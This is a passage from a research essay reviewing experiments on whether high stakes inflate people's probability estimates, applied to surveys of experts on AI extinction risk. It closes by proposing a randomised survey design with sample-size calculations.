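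Other errors were larger. When fewer than 5% of the trees were yellow, people in the sour-apple groups of the first two experiments, who had almost nothing at stake, gave an average estimate of 13%, more than double the true figure.

### When nobody can act

In the bomb experiments, a pilot running out of fuel had to release a bomb over an area of river and land. The bomb would do no harm in the river. Some participants read that the land was a crowded city, where people would die, and others that it was empty fields. Both groups used the same maps to estimate the chance of the bomb hitting land, and their estimates were much the same.

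Harris's explanation is that a wrong estimate does no harm here, because the bomb will fall whatever anyone thinks. In the orchard, the farmer might still keep his daughter away, so too low an estimate could lead to her death. But the bomb experiments are weak evidence on their own, since samples of 61 and 110 could easily have missed a three-point difference.

Harris and colleagues therefore tested the explanation with a new version of the orchard experiment, in which everyone read about poisonous apples. One group learned that the farmer had tried everything and could do no more to protect his daughter. The other learned that he was considering an electric fence, which might hurt her, and wanted their estimate to help him decide. The second group's estimates averaged about three points higher, although the two groups agreed about the grid with the most yellow trees.

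The last experiment concerned debris falling from aircraft over a British air force training site. When the air force was still choosing a site and had asked for the estimate, participants gave higher estimates if the land was a town than if it was wasteland. When no other site was available, the kind of land made no reliable difference. This supports the explanation, but not conclusively, because the overall test for such a pattern was not significant. Harris relied on planned comparisons instead. The figure printed for the most important comparison would not be significant as labelled, and it fits the other results only if the label is a misprint.

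Harris and colleagues changed two things at once in these experiments. The farmer with the fence could act, and he had also asked for advice. Either change might have raised the estimates. Which one did matters for AI surveys, because a researcher filling in an anonymous form knows that governments could act on AI risk, but no government has asked for that researcher's estimate.

Harris also applies the explanation to Weber's mixed results with verbal probabilities. Severity reliably raised people's numbers in only one set of scenarios, which included a person deciding whether to have a flu vaccination that might have life-threatening side effects. In the other scenarios, a doctor mentioned a possible illness at an annual check-up and the patient had nothing to decide.

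If Harris is right, experts who think nothing can prevent an AI catastrophe have little reason to skew their estimates. Comparing these experts with more hopeful colleagues wouldn't be enough to test this, because someone who thinks no precaution will work has an honest reason to give a higher probability.

### Whether the belief moves or only the answer

The orchard experiments don't show whether people believed their higher estimates. Harris thinks they probably did, partly because of a bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese. Pairs of participants haggled over a used truck, and each privately estimated the other's limit, meaning the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would take. The estimates were too optimistic, even though nobody had a reason to exaggerate them. When participants later revealed their real limits to each other, some still trusted their own estimates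 and concluded that the other person was lying.

People can also shift a probability on purpose. Harris describes an experiment by Slovic in which participants estimated which of several bags their chips came from. Some bags would cost them money, and Slovic also paid for accuracy. Some participants raised the probability of the costly bags to insure themselves, since a payment for accuracy would offset some of the loss. The farmer facing drought could do much the same.

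*Does Utility Bias Mental Simulations of Risky Events?* later tested more directly Weber's suggestion that fear leads people to imagine more high values than low ones. Across four experiments, a total of 206 people were asked to generate possible outcomes at random. Most people's outcomes showed no systematic effect of how good or bad each one was. When people made a single prediction, they tended to be optimistic. Stakes may still change what people believe, but usually they don't seem to do so by skewing the outcomes people imagine.

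Weber's review describes two groups of researchers who found that people gave largely undistorted probabilities when asked for them directly, which is some reassurance for anyone running a survey. Weber concluded that much of the apparent distortion in other experiments came from inferring people's probabilities from their choices.

### Arousal as a rival explanation

In *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, Vosgerau (2010) proposed that people with a stake in an outcome may mistake their excitement or fear for a sign that it is likely, and reported four studies in support. In the first, arousal raised people's estimates of likelihood. The next two indicated that people were misreading arousal caused by their stake in the outcome, whether that outcome was good or bad. The last found optimism and pessimism of this kind among soccer fans.

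Asymmetric loss and arousal have different implications for AI. If Vosgerau's arousal account is right, researchers who care intensely about AI might overestimate the chance of a wonderful future as well as a terrible one, and they would do so whether or not anyone could act on their estimates.

The evidence favours asymmetric loss, though neither effect looks large. Harris found no reliable difference between a bomb about to destroy a city and one about to hit a field, though the first should be more arousing. Harris also ran four experiments with good outcomes, such as winning a £9,820 watch instead of a £9.99 paperweight, and found that a better prize didn't raise people's estimates. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) had already reviewed the research on wishful thinking and found limited evidence that wanting an outcome makes people think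 it more likely.

De Molière and Harris (2016) repeated the arousal research in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis* and could not reproduce Vosgerau's results. Their combined analysis favoured the conclusion that there is no effect. Harris had a competing explanation to defend, so a replication by a team committed to neither explanation would be more persuasive.

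### Doctors' estimates of serious disease

Doctors estimate probabilities for real patients and act on them, and researchers can often check the estimates against test results. *Physician and Medical Student Bias in Evaluating Diagnostic Information* (Wallsten, 1981) examined whether the seriousness of a disease biases a diagnosis. In data that Wallsten reanalysed, radiographers overrated the chance that a growth was a malignant tumour rather than a harmless cyst or a normal variation, as would be expected under asymmetric loss.

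But malignant tumours are also rarer than harmless findings, and people tend to overestimate rare things of every kind. Levy and Hershey raised this objection in 2008, and Harris extends it to weather forecasters, who overestimate the chance of severe storms. Neither group of experts necessarily exaggerated because of the stakes. Human extinction would be both terrible and unprecedented, so we can't conclude from a high average estimate of its probability that the stakes raised the estimate.

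In *Availability, Wishful Thinking, and Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments for Patients with Suspected Bacteremia*, Poses and Anthony (1991) found the opposite pattern at one hospital. They studied 227 patients whose doctors had ordered tests for bacteria in the blood. The doctors overestimated the chance of infection for most of them, but gave lower estimates for the patients they thought would be most likely to die if infected. This difference remained after Poses and Anthony allowed for how ill the patients were, and they called it wishful thinking.

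The doctors' general overestimate could have come from a shared fear of missing an infection or from vivid memories, since those who recalled recent patients with infected blood gave different estimates from those who didn't. AI researchers have no past extinctions to remember, though they may have seen AI systems misbehave recently. The lower estimates for the most vulnerable patients are harder to reconcile with asymmetric loss. The doctors had already ordered the test, so they may have felt less depended on their guess.

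A decision can also influence a probability estimate. *Distorting the probability of treatment success to justify treatment decisions* (Levy and Hershey, 2006) describes people who distort a treatment's chance of success to fit their decision about it. They distort the chance that the treatment works, not the chance that the patient is ill.

A supporter of an AI pause could do the same. Suppose she thinks a catastrophe would be 200 times as bad as a pause, puts the risk at 4% and expects a pause to remove 5% of that risk. By her own figures, a pause isn't worthwhile. She could justify a pause by claiming that the risk is above 10%, or by keeping her risk estimate at 4% and claiming that a pause would remove more than 12.5% of it. A survey that covered only the risk would miss the second distortion.

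### Better estimates, the same prescriptions

Doctors at a university health service in Pennsylvania used to overestimate how many of their patients with sore throats had a streptococcal infection, which antibiotics can treat. They then took a course designed to improve their estimates. In *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*, Poses, Cebul and Wigton (1995) went back to the data to see whether the doctors' prescribing had changed too.

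The doctors' overestimates fell markedly after the course, but they prescribed antibiotics to 90 of 225 patients (40%), compared with 100 of 290 (34.5%) before it. That rise could easily be chance. If we treat each patient as a separate observation, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 14. Doctors at a similar clinic in Nebraska heard a standard lecture instead, and neither their estimates nor their prescribing changed much.

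Lower estimates need not change a decision if they stay above the action threshold. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because most patients at the Pennsylvania clinic got no antibiotics. If the doctors were using a threshold, many patients were already below it, and a marked fall in the estimates should have moved more patients below it.

The doctors may have chosen treatments without using their probability estimates. Poses and colleagues found that the relationship between patients' symptoms and their treatment hardly changed. A doctor who prescribes after seeing a fever and swollen tonsils may work out a probability only when a researcher asks for one.

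Loss-driven reporting would also fit this result. Suppose a doctor thinks the chance of infection is 10%, but she tells the researchers 31% because she considers a missed infection four times as bad as an unnecessary prescription. The course teaches her to report 10%. Her beliefs about her patients don't change, and neither does her prescribing, because she had always based it on the 10%.

Doctors may also have cared more about a probability that the course didn't cover. Brehaut, Poses and colleagues (2007) argue in *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* that treatment decisions often depend on the chances of benefit and harm from the treatment. In their earlier pilot study of heart failure, doctors had used such estimates to choose a treatment. The researchers suspected that doctors overprescribe for sore throats because they overestimate the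 benefits of antibiotics and underestimate the harms. A doctor who thinks antibiotics help most sore throats will keep prescribing them after learning that few are streptococcal.

An AI expert's advice could be just as hard to change. If someone convinced her that the risk was 3% instead of 20% and she still wanted a pause, her threshold for recommending one might be below 3%, she might have other reasons for wanting it, or she might have believed 3% all along. Her unchanged advice wouldn't show whether her original 20% was sincere or exaggerated.

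### An audience at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger of superhuman AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience anonymously before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). They could match both sets of answers for 89 of about 180 people.

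The audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded". They also said whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
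| Agree it should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The median overstates the change, because people chose from wide ranges and a few different answers could move the median into the next range. Most people (54 of 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and six a lower one.

About 83 of the 89 people already agreed that AI risk should be a priority before the event, so the event could have won over six more at most. This is a **ceiling effect**, which occurs when people's first answers are so close to the top of a scale that they have little room to rise. A small change in agreement therefore doesn't show that the event affected people's views on what should be done less than it affected their beliefs about the risk.

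The number of people who agreed strongly is more informative. It rose from about 65 before the event to 76 after it. At least 11 of the 24 people who had not already agreed strongly therefore came to do so, a larger share than the 29 of 89 who raised their probability. Among people whose answers could still rise, opinions about priority may have shifted at least as readily as estimates of the risk.

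Agreeing with the statement commits people to little. Before the event, at least 36% of the audience both put the risk below 40% and agreed that it should be a priority. Answers could have changed more if the question had been about a measure with serious downsides, such as a ten-year ban on training larger models.

Kestin and Soares had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions twice but heard a talk about something else. They therefore can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering again an hour later in the same room as the speaker. They acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher figures, even anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unpersuaded people were more likely to skip the second, the matched answers exaggerate the event's effect.

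Even with a control group, the event wouldn't have been a clean test of whether beliefs change recommendations. A talk about everyone dying may persuade people that extinction is likely, but it may also make them dread it more. If dread affects reported probabilities, it could have raised both answers without changing what the audience believed about the evidence. Kestin and Soares point out that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them, and take this as a sign that these people's beliefs really changed. The increased confidence does count against the idea that people merely gave the answer the speaker wanted, but people can also become more confident in a belief shaped by fear.

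### How far the results apply to AI experts

None of these researchers varied the stakes, or what the answers were for, in a question about AI risk. Grace and colleagues' split-ballot experiment had a similar design, but its three wordings differed in the cause of the catastrophe and the time limit, not in how bad the catastrophe would be or who would use the estimates. Applying these findings to AI experts therefore means extrapolating from internet volunteers who judged imaginary orchards and doctors who judged common illnesses.

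AI experts have more room to shift their estimates than the volunteers did. A volunteer looking at a grid that is half yellow might hesitate between 45% and 55%, and even a strong fear of poisoned apples won't move their estimate far outside that range. An AI researcher might find anything from 0.5% to 20% defensible. If people choose the safer end of the range they find plausible, as Weber's account suggests, the stakes could affect the researcher's estimate far more than they affected the volunteers'.

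Expertise might reduce the effect. At Harvard, 60% of those who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates after the event, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. Ten people are too few to establish much, and an expert who resists a new argument could still hold an old estimate inflated by fear. The doctors who overestimated infections were professionals too, and they had an advantage that AI experts lack, because lab tests would soon show whether each patient was infected.

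The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Participants in the orchard experiment raised their estimates when the victim was a fictional child, but the hospital doctors lowered theirs for the real patients with the most to lose. AI researchers are estimating the chance that they and their families will die, possibly because of their own work, so some may lower their estimates as the doctors did.

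The size of the effect is hardest to extrapolate to small probabilities. In the orchard experiments, which compared sour and poisonous apples, Harris found no sign that severity added more percentage points at some probabilities than at others. If stakes always add about three points, an expert who believes the risk is 1% will report about 4%, which roughly quadruples the odds. If stakes instead multiply the odds by 1.2, as the loss-driven formula implies for a weak effect, the same expert will report 1.2%. The orchard experiments can't show which is right, because participants answered in steps of five percentage points and the rarest bad apples grew on almost 5% of the trees.

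## How to design a survey that separates the two

A new survey could vary the stakes in a question about AI catastrophe to see whether experts' probabilities change. It could also ask questions needed to interpret those probabilities, such as how well a precaution would work and how much risk each expert would accept. Its designers could learn from two earlier projects, one on the economics of the distant future and one on forecasting existential risk.

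### Economists who took a recommendation apart

A government deciding whether to pay now for benefits in the distant future needs a discount rate, the percentage of its value that a benefit loses for each year of waiting. At 2% a year, a $100 benefit a century from now is worth about $14 today. At 4%, it is worth about $2. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (*Discounting disentangled*, 2018) contacted 627 researchers who had published on the subject, and 185 gave numerical answers.

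Respondents forecast economic growth and interest rates. They also made value judgements about how much less the welfare of later generations should count with each passing year (the rate of time preference) and how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer (the elasticity). Finally, they recommended a discount rate.

A textbook formula, the Ramsey rule, combines three of these components:

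discount rate = time preference + elasticity × growth

An economist who chooses 1% for time preference and 1 for the elasticity, and expects 2% growth, should recommend 3% by this rule. On average, the economists' own components implied a rate of 3.48%, but they recommended 2.27%. The two figures matched for only 36 of them. In many of their comments, the economists explained why the two differed. Some had recommended a lower rate because future growth is uncertain, while others had recommended a higher one because the government could earn more by investing elsewhere.

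Applying the rule backwards to the economists' average recommendation gives a time preference of about −0.1%, as if later generations mattered slightly more than the present one. The economists actually gave an average of 1.1%, so the inference would have been badly wrong about their values. Inferring an expert's credence from her advice about AI could fail in the same way, because she may have reasons that the researcher's formula leaves out.

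### Keeping forecasts apart from advocacy

In a 2022 plan for forecasting tournaments, Karger and colleagues proposed measuring forecasts, explanations and policy judgements separately. In one contest, teams would score points for explanations that made another team's forecasts more accurate. A team that exaggerated climate dangers to win support for a carbon tax would lose points.

Karger and colleagues would have policymakers allow for the greater harm of a missed catastrophe themselves, after receiving the forecasts. They would rather educate policymakers who ignore any risk below 1% than raise the forecasts.

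They also predicted that people who see a catastrophe as imminent would be the most willing to overestimate the risk, and would insist that they believed their overestimates. If that is right, researchers can't find out who exaggerates by asking respondents. They need a comparison that works even when respondents aren't candid or don't know that the stakes have influenced them.

### Six questions

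Respondents would first read this description of a precaution: "From tomorrow, nobody may train an AI model with more computing power than the largest model trained so far. The halt lasts two years, and every country enforces it." They would then answer six questions.

1. If this halt does not happen, what is the probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period ending before 2050? Include both deliberate misuse and AI acting outside human control.
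2. If the halt starts tomorrow and nothing else changes, what is the probability of the same event?
3. Now suppose the halt were certain to prevent that event. What is the lowest probability of the event, without the halt, at which you would support halting?
4. Should governments adopt the halt as first described?
5. How many US dollars should the world spend next year on research to make such an event less likely?
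6. How many US dollars do you think the world is spending on that research this year?

Question 1 provides the reported probability. EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, written for European food safety experts, requires a well-defined question and a decision about how to express the probability before experts give any judgement. Respondents would type a percentage with as many decimal places as they like, and the form would also show it as odds ("0.2%, or 1 in 500") before they confirmed it. Broad ranges would hide small changes. The 40–60% option that Kestin and Soares offered their Harvard audience covers 0.8 on the log-odds scale, so the odds a person assigns could rise by more than half without changing which option they choose.

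Question 2 shows how well the respondent expects the halt to work. Karger and colleagues recommend asking about immediate adoption, even though it is impossible, so that forecasters don't have to wonder when or why a government would act. The precaution also has to be specific. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, the experts differed on what counted as a policy action, which may have affected their answers.

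Question 3 gives the action threshold, and therefore the loss ratio. Because the halt is certain to work in this question, doubts about its effectiveness can't affect the answer. An answer of 5% means the respondent thinks the halt is worth its drawbacks if it removes at least five percentage points of risk.

Researchers can therefore predict the answer to question 4 from the first three. Suppose an expert with a threshold of 5% believes the halt would cut the risk from 2% to 1% but, like the loss-driven expert in the earlier example, reports 28% and 16%. The reported reduction of 12 points exceeds her threshold, so it should justify the halt. But if her advice is sincere, she answers "no" to question 4 because she believes the halt would remove only one point of risk. A single mismatch is weak evidence, since she may have other objections, as the economists did. The evidence would be stronger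 if such mismatches became much more common when researchers emphasised the stakes.

Questions 5 and 6 put the recommendation into dollars and show how it compares with what the respondent thinks the world already spends. People can be very wrong about existing budgets, and their mistakes affect what they recommend. According to IGC (2026), a research institute at Florida State University, Americans typically guess that foreign aid takes 20% to 25% of the federal budget, far more than it does. *Information and Preferences for Public Spending* (2016) reports German experiments in which people who learned how much the government was spending became much less likely to support more spending, in areas from social security to defence. IZA, which published the paper, reports that the change came mainly from people who had underestimated the existing budget.

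### Three random assignments

The six answers still don't include the expert's credence. Researchers can test whether something other than credence affects the reported probability by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of the survey. The groups should then have similar credences on average, so a clear difference between their reports would come from the version they received.

| What differs between the halves | If reports are loss-driven | If they are not |
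|---|---|---|
| One half reads a sentence about the scale of the deaths before question 1 | That half reports higher probabilities | No difference |
| One half learns that the results will inform policy | In that half, supporters of caution report higher probabilities and opponents lower ones | No difference |
| One half gives its recommendations before its probabilities | In that half, supporters and opponents are further apart | The same gap in both halves |

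The extra sentence could describe the stakes by saying that the event would kill at least 800 million people, more than ten times as many as the Second World War. Question 1 already implies this, so the sentence adds no evidence about how likely the event is.

A higher average in that half still wouldn't prove that potential losses influence the probabilities people report, because a vivid description can make an event easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely. A third version could help by stressing the harm a false alarm would do, such as patients who die waiting for a cure that the halt delayed. If potential losses do influence the answers, people who read this version should report lower probabilities than those who read the neutral wording. Vividness alone would not obviously have that effect.

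If the sentence about deaths doesn't change the probabilities, the thresholds from question 3 help to explain why. If the sentence lowers the thresholds, the respondents took the stakes more seriously without changing their forecasts, which is good evidence against loss-driven reporting. If the thresholds don't change either, the sentence may have failed to affect experts who already knew how terrible the event would be.

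Economists who ask people what they would pay for public goods call a survey "consequential" if respondents care about the policy and think their answers might influence it. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) describes scripts that assure respondents of this influence. In one study it reviews, people who thought their answers would influence policy said they would pay more for renewable energy. But most of this evidence relies on what respondents say about their own perceptions, and people who already favour a policy may be more likely to think a survey about it matters, a problem that random assignment avoids.

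Drupp and colleagues told all their respondents that the answers would help improve decisions about public investment, so they had no comparison group. In an AI survey, the organisers could tell half the respondents that a particular government body will receive the results, and tell the other half nothing about how anyone will use them. The organisers would have to find a body that wants the results, or they would be lying to the first half.

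Because the message might change people's advice as well as their probabilities, researchers should sort supporters from opponents by a question asked before the message, such as whether they would like AI progress to be faster or slower. If the message moves the two groups' probabilities further apart, some respondents are probably trying to influence policy. If only the sentence about deaths has an effect, fear may be changing what people believe or which number they feel comfortable giving, without any intent to persuade.

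The order of the questions may affect the answers. An expert who has just called for or rejected a halt may want to give a probability that justifies that position. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025), a study of people who plan and carry out policy, always asked about preferred policies before beliefs, to keep the two separate. That order stops the stated beliefs from influencing the preferences, but the preferences can still influence the beliefs. Randomising the order would show whether they do.

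The order comparison is the hardest of the three to interpret, because honest respondents may also change an answer to look consistent, whatever they think about the losses. People who have already recommended caution may feel less need to include it in their probability, which would lower the average instead of widening the gap.

All three comparisons measure only how experts' answers change when the survey changes. A researcher who has said "20%" in public for years will probably say 20% in every version, even if fear of a catastrophe raised that number long ago.

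### How many people to ask

Suppose researchers want to detect whether the sentence about deaths raises reports by 0.5 on the log-odds scale. That multiplies the odds by about 1.65, turning 5% into 8%. Suppose also that the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of how much they vary from person to person, is 2. The number of people needed for each version is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (shift)²

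which comes to 2 × 7.85 × 4 / 0.25, or about 251.

The formula compares the true shift with the gap between the two halves' averages that chance alone would typically produce. With 251 people in each half, this chance gap, called the standard error, is about 0.18. By the usual 5% standard, researchers count a measured gap as real only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 0.35. A true shift of 0.5 is 2.8 standard errors from zero, 0.84 beyond that cut-off. Measured gaps scatter around the true shift, and about 80% of them fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below it, so the survey has an 80% chance of detecting the shift (80% power).

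The same 502 people can take part in all three comparisons, because a computer can assign each person's wording, message and order independently. If supporters of caution move up by 0.5 and opponents move down by 0.5, the gap between them widens by 1, and 502 people are also enough to detect that change, provided the two groups are equal in size. If only one group moves, the gap widens by 0.5, and researchers need about 2,000 people.

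A standard deviation of 2 may be too optimistic. The middle half of the answers to Grace and colleagues' plainest extinction question spanned 19 percentage points, with a median of 5%. If that range ran from 1% to 20%, the standard deviation in log-odds would be about 2.4, and each version would need about 360 people. Making three comparisons also raises the risk of a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by three corrects for this but increases the sample to about 480 people per version, or 960 in total. At the 2023 survey's 15% response rate, that would take about 6,400 invitations. Paying each respondent $50 would cost $48,000.

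This design would still not reliably detect small effects. The first orchard experiment, in which severity moved estimates by about five percentage points, found a shift of only about 0.2 near the middle of the scale. Detecting a shift that small would take about 1,570 people per version, even with a standard deviation of 2 and no correction for multiple comparisons. Two versions would therefore need more than 3,100 people, while the whole 2023 survey had 2,778.

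### Practical problems and the price of fixing them

Experts are busy, and some quit long questionnaires before the end. Of the 111 people surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only 87 reached the final third. Grace and colleagues kept their survey manageable by giving most questions to a random subset of respondents. That would not work for this survey, because researchers need all six answers from the same person. They would have to shorten it by leaving out other topics instead. They should also check whether more people quit one version than another, because the remaining groups might then not be comparable.

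Fatigue can spoil answers even when nobody quits. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) describes "satisficing", in which respondents give an answer just good enough to get past the question. A tired respondent might type 5% for questions 1 and 3 without much thought. Asking for a reason after question 1 would slow people down and help researchers interpret odd combinations, as the economists' comments did. But it would also take time, and researchers would have to read about a thousand explanations.

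Respondents may also adjust later answers to fit earlier ones. In the economists' survey, few made their recommendation match the components they had just entered, which is somewhat reassuring. But matching them with the Ramsey rule takes some arithmetic, and it is much easier to notice that 10% is higher than 5%. Researchers could hide earlier answers, or collect the recommendations a week later, though some people would drop out before then. Saeri and colleagues kept 79% of their experts through three rounds. At that rate, researchers would have to start with about 1,200 people to finish with 960.

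Some experts have only a vague sense of the probability, and a single number makes their estimate look more precise than it is. A "don't know" option would help. The flame-retardant experts complained that they could choose "very low confidence" but couldn't say they didn't know. With that option, fewer experts would give estimates, perhaps far fewer for question 3, since 24% of the national security practitioners said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable risk.

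Researchers could also ask for two more numbers, the lowest and highest probabilities that the respondent considers reasonable. Drupp and colleagues did something similar when they surveyed economists about discount rates. The recommended rates ranged from 0% to 10%, but 92% of the economists would have been comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. In an AI survey, the range would show how much room each person has to choose a safer-sounding number. If the sentence about deaths moved the main answers towards the top of people's ranges but didn't change the ranges, people would probably be reporting a different number without having changed their view of the evidence.

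An answer of 0% causes a technical problem because it has no log-odds. The form could ask anyone who enters 0% whether they mean less than 1 in 1,000, less than 1 in a million or truly impossible. Those options might influence the answers, so every version of the survey should include the same ones. Karger and colleagues would also train people to work with probabilities below 1% before they forecast. That might suit a months-long tournament, but the training could easily take longer than this whole survey.

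Non-response distorts the averages more than it distorts comparisons between the randomly assigned halves. Even if worried researchers are more likely to reply, random assignment will make them about equally common in both halves, so a difference between the halves is still meaningful for the people who took part. But it may not hold for people who ignored the invitation, since they might react differently to the stakes.

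To check whether non-respondents differed, Drupp and colleagues emailed and telephoned 60 randomly chosen people who hadn't replied. Of the 38 who responded, 24 only explained why they hadn't taken part, mostly citing a lack of time or expertise. The other 14 recommended an average rate of 2.02%, close to the original respondents' 2.27%. A similar check would take weeks of calls, and with so few answers researchers could easily miss a moderate difference between respondents and non-respondents.
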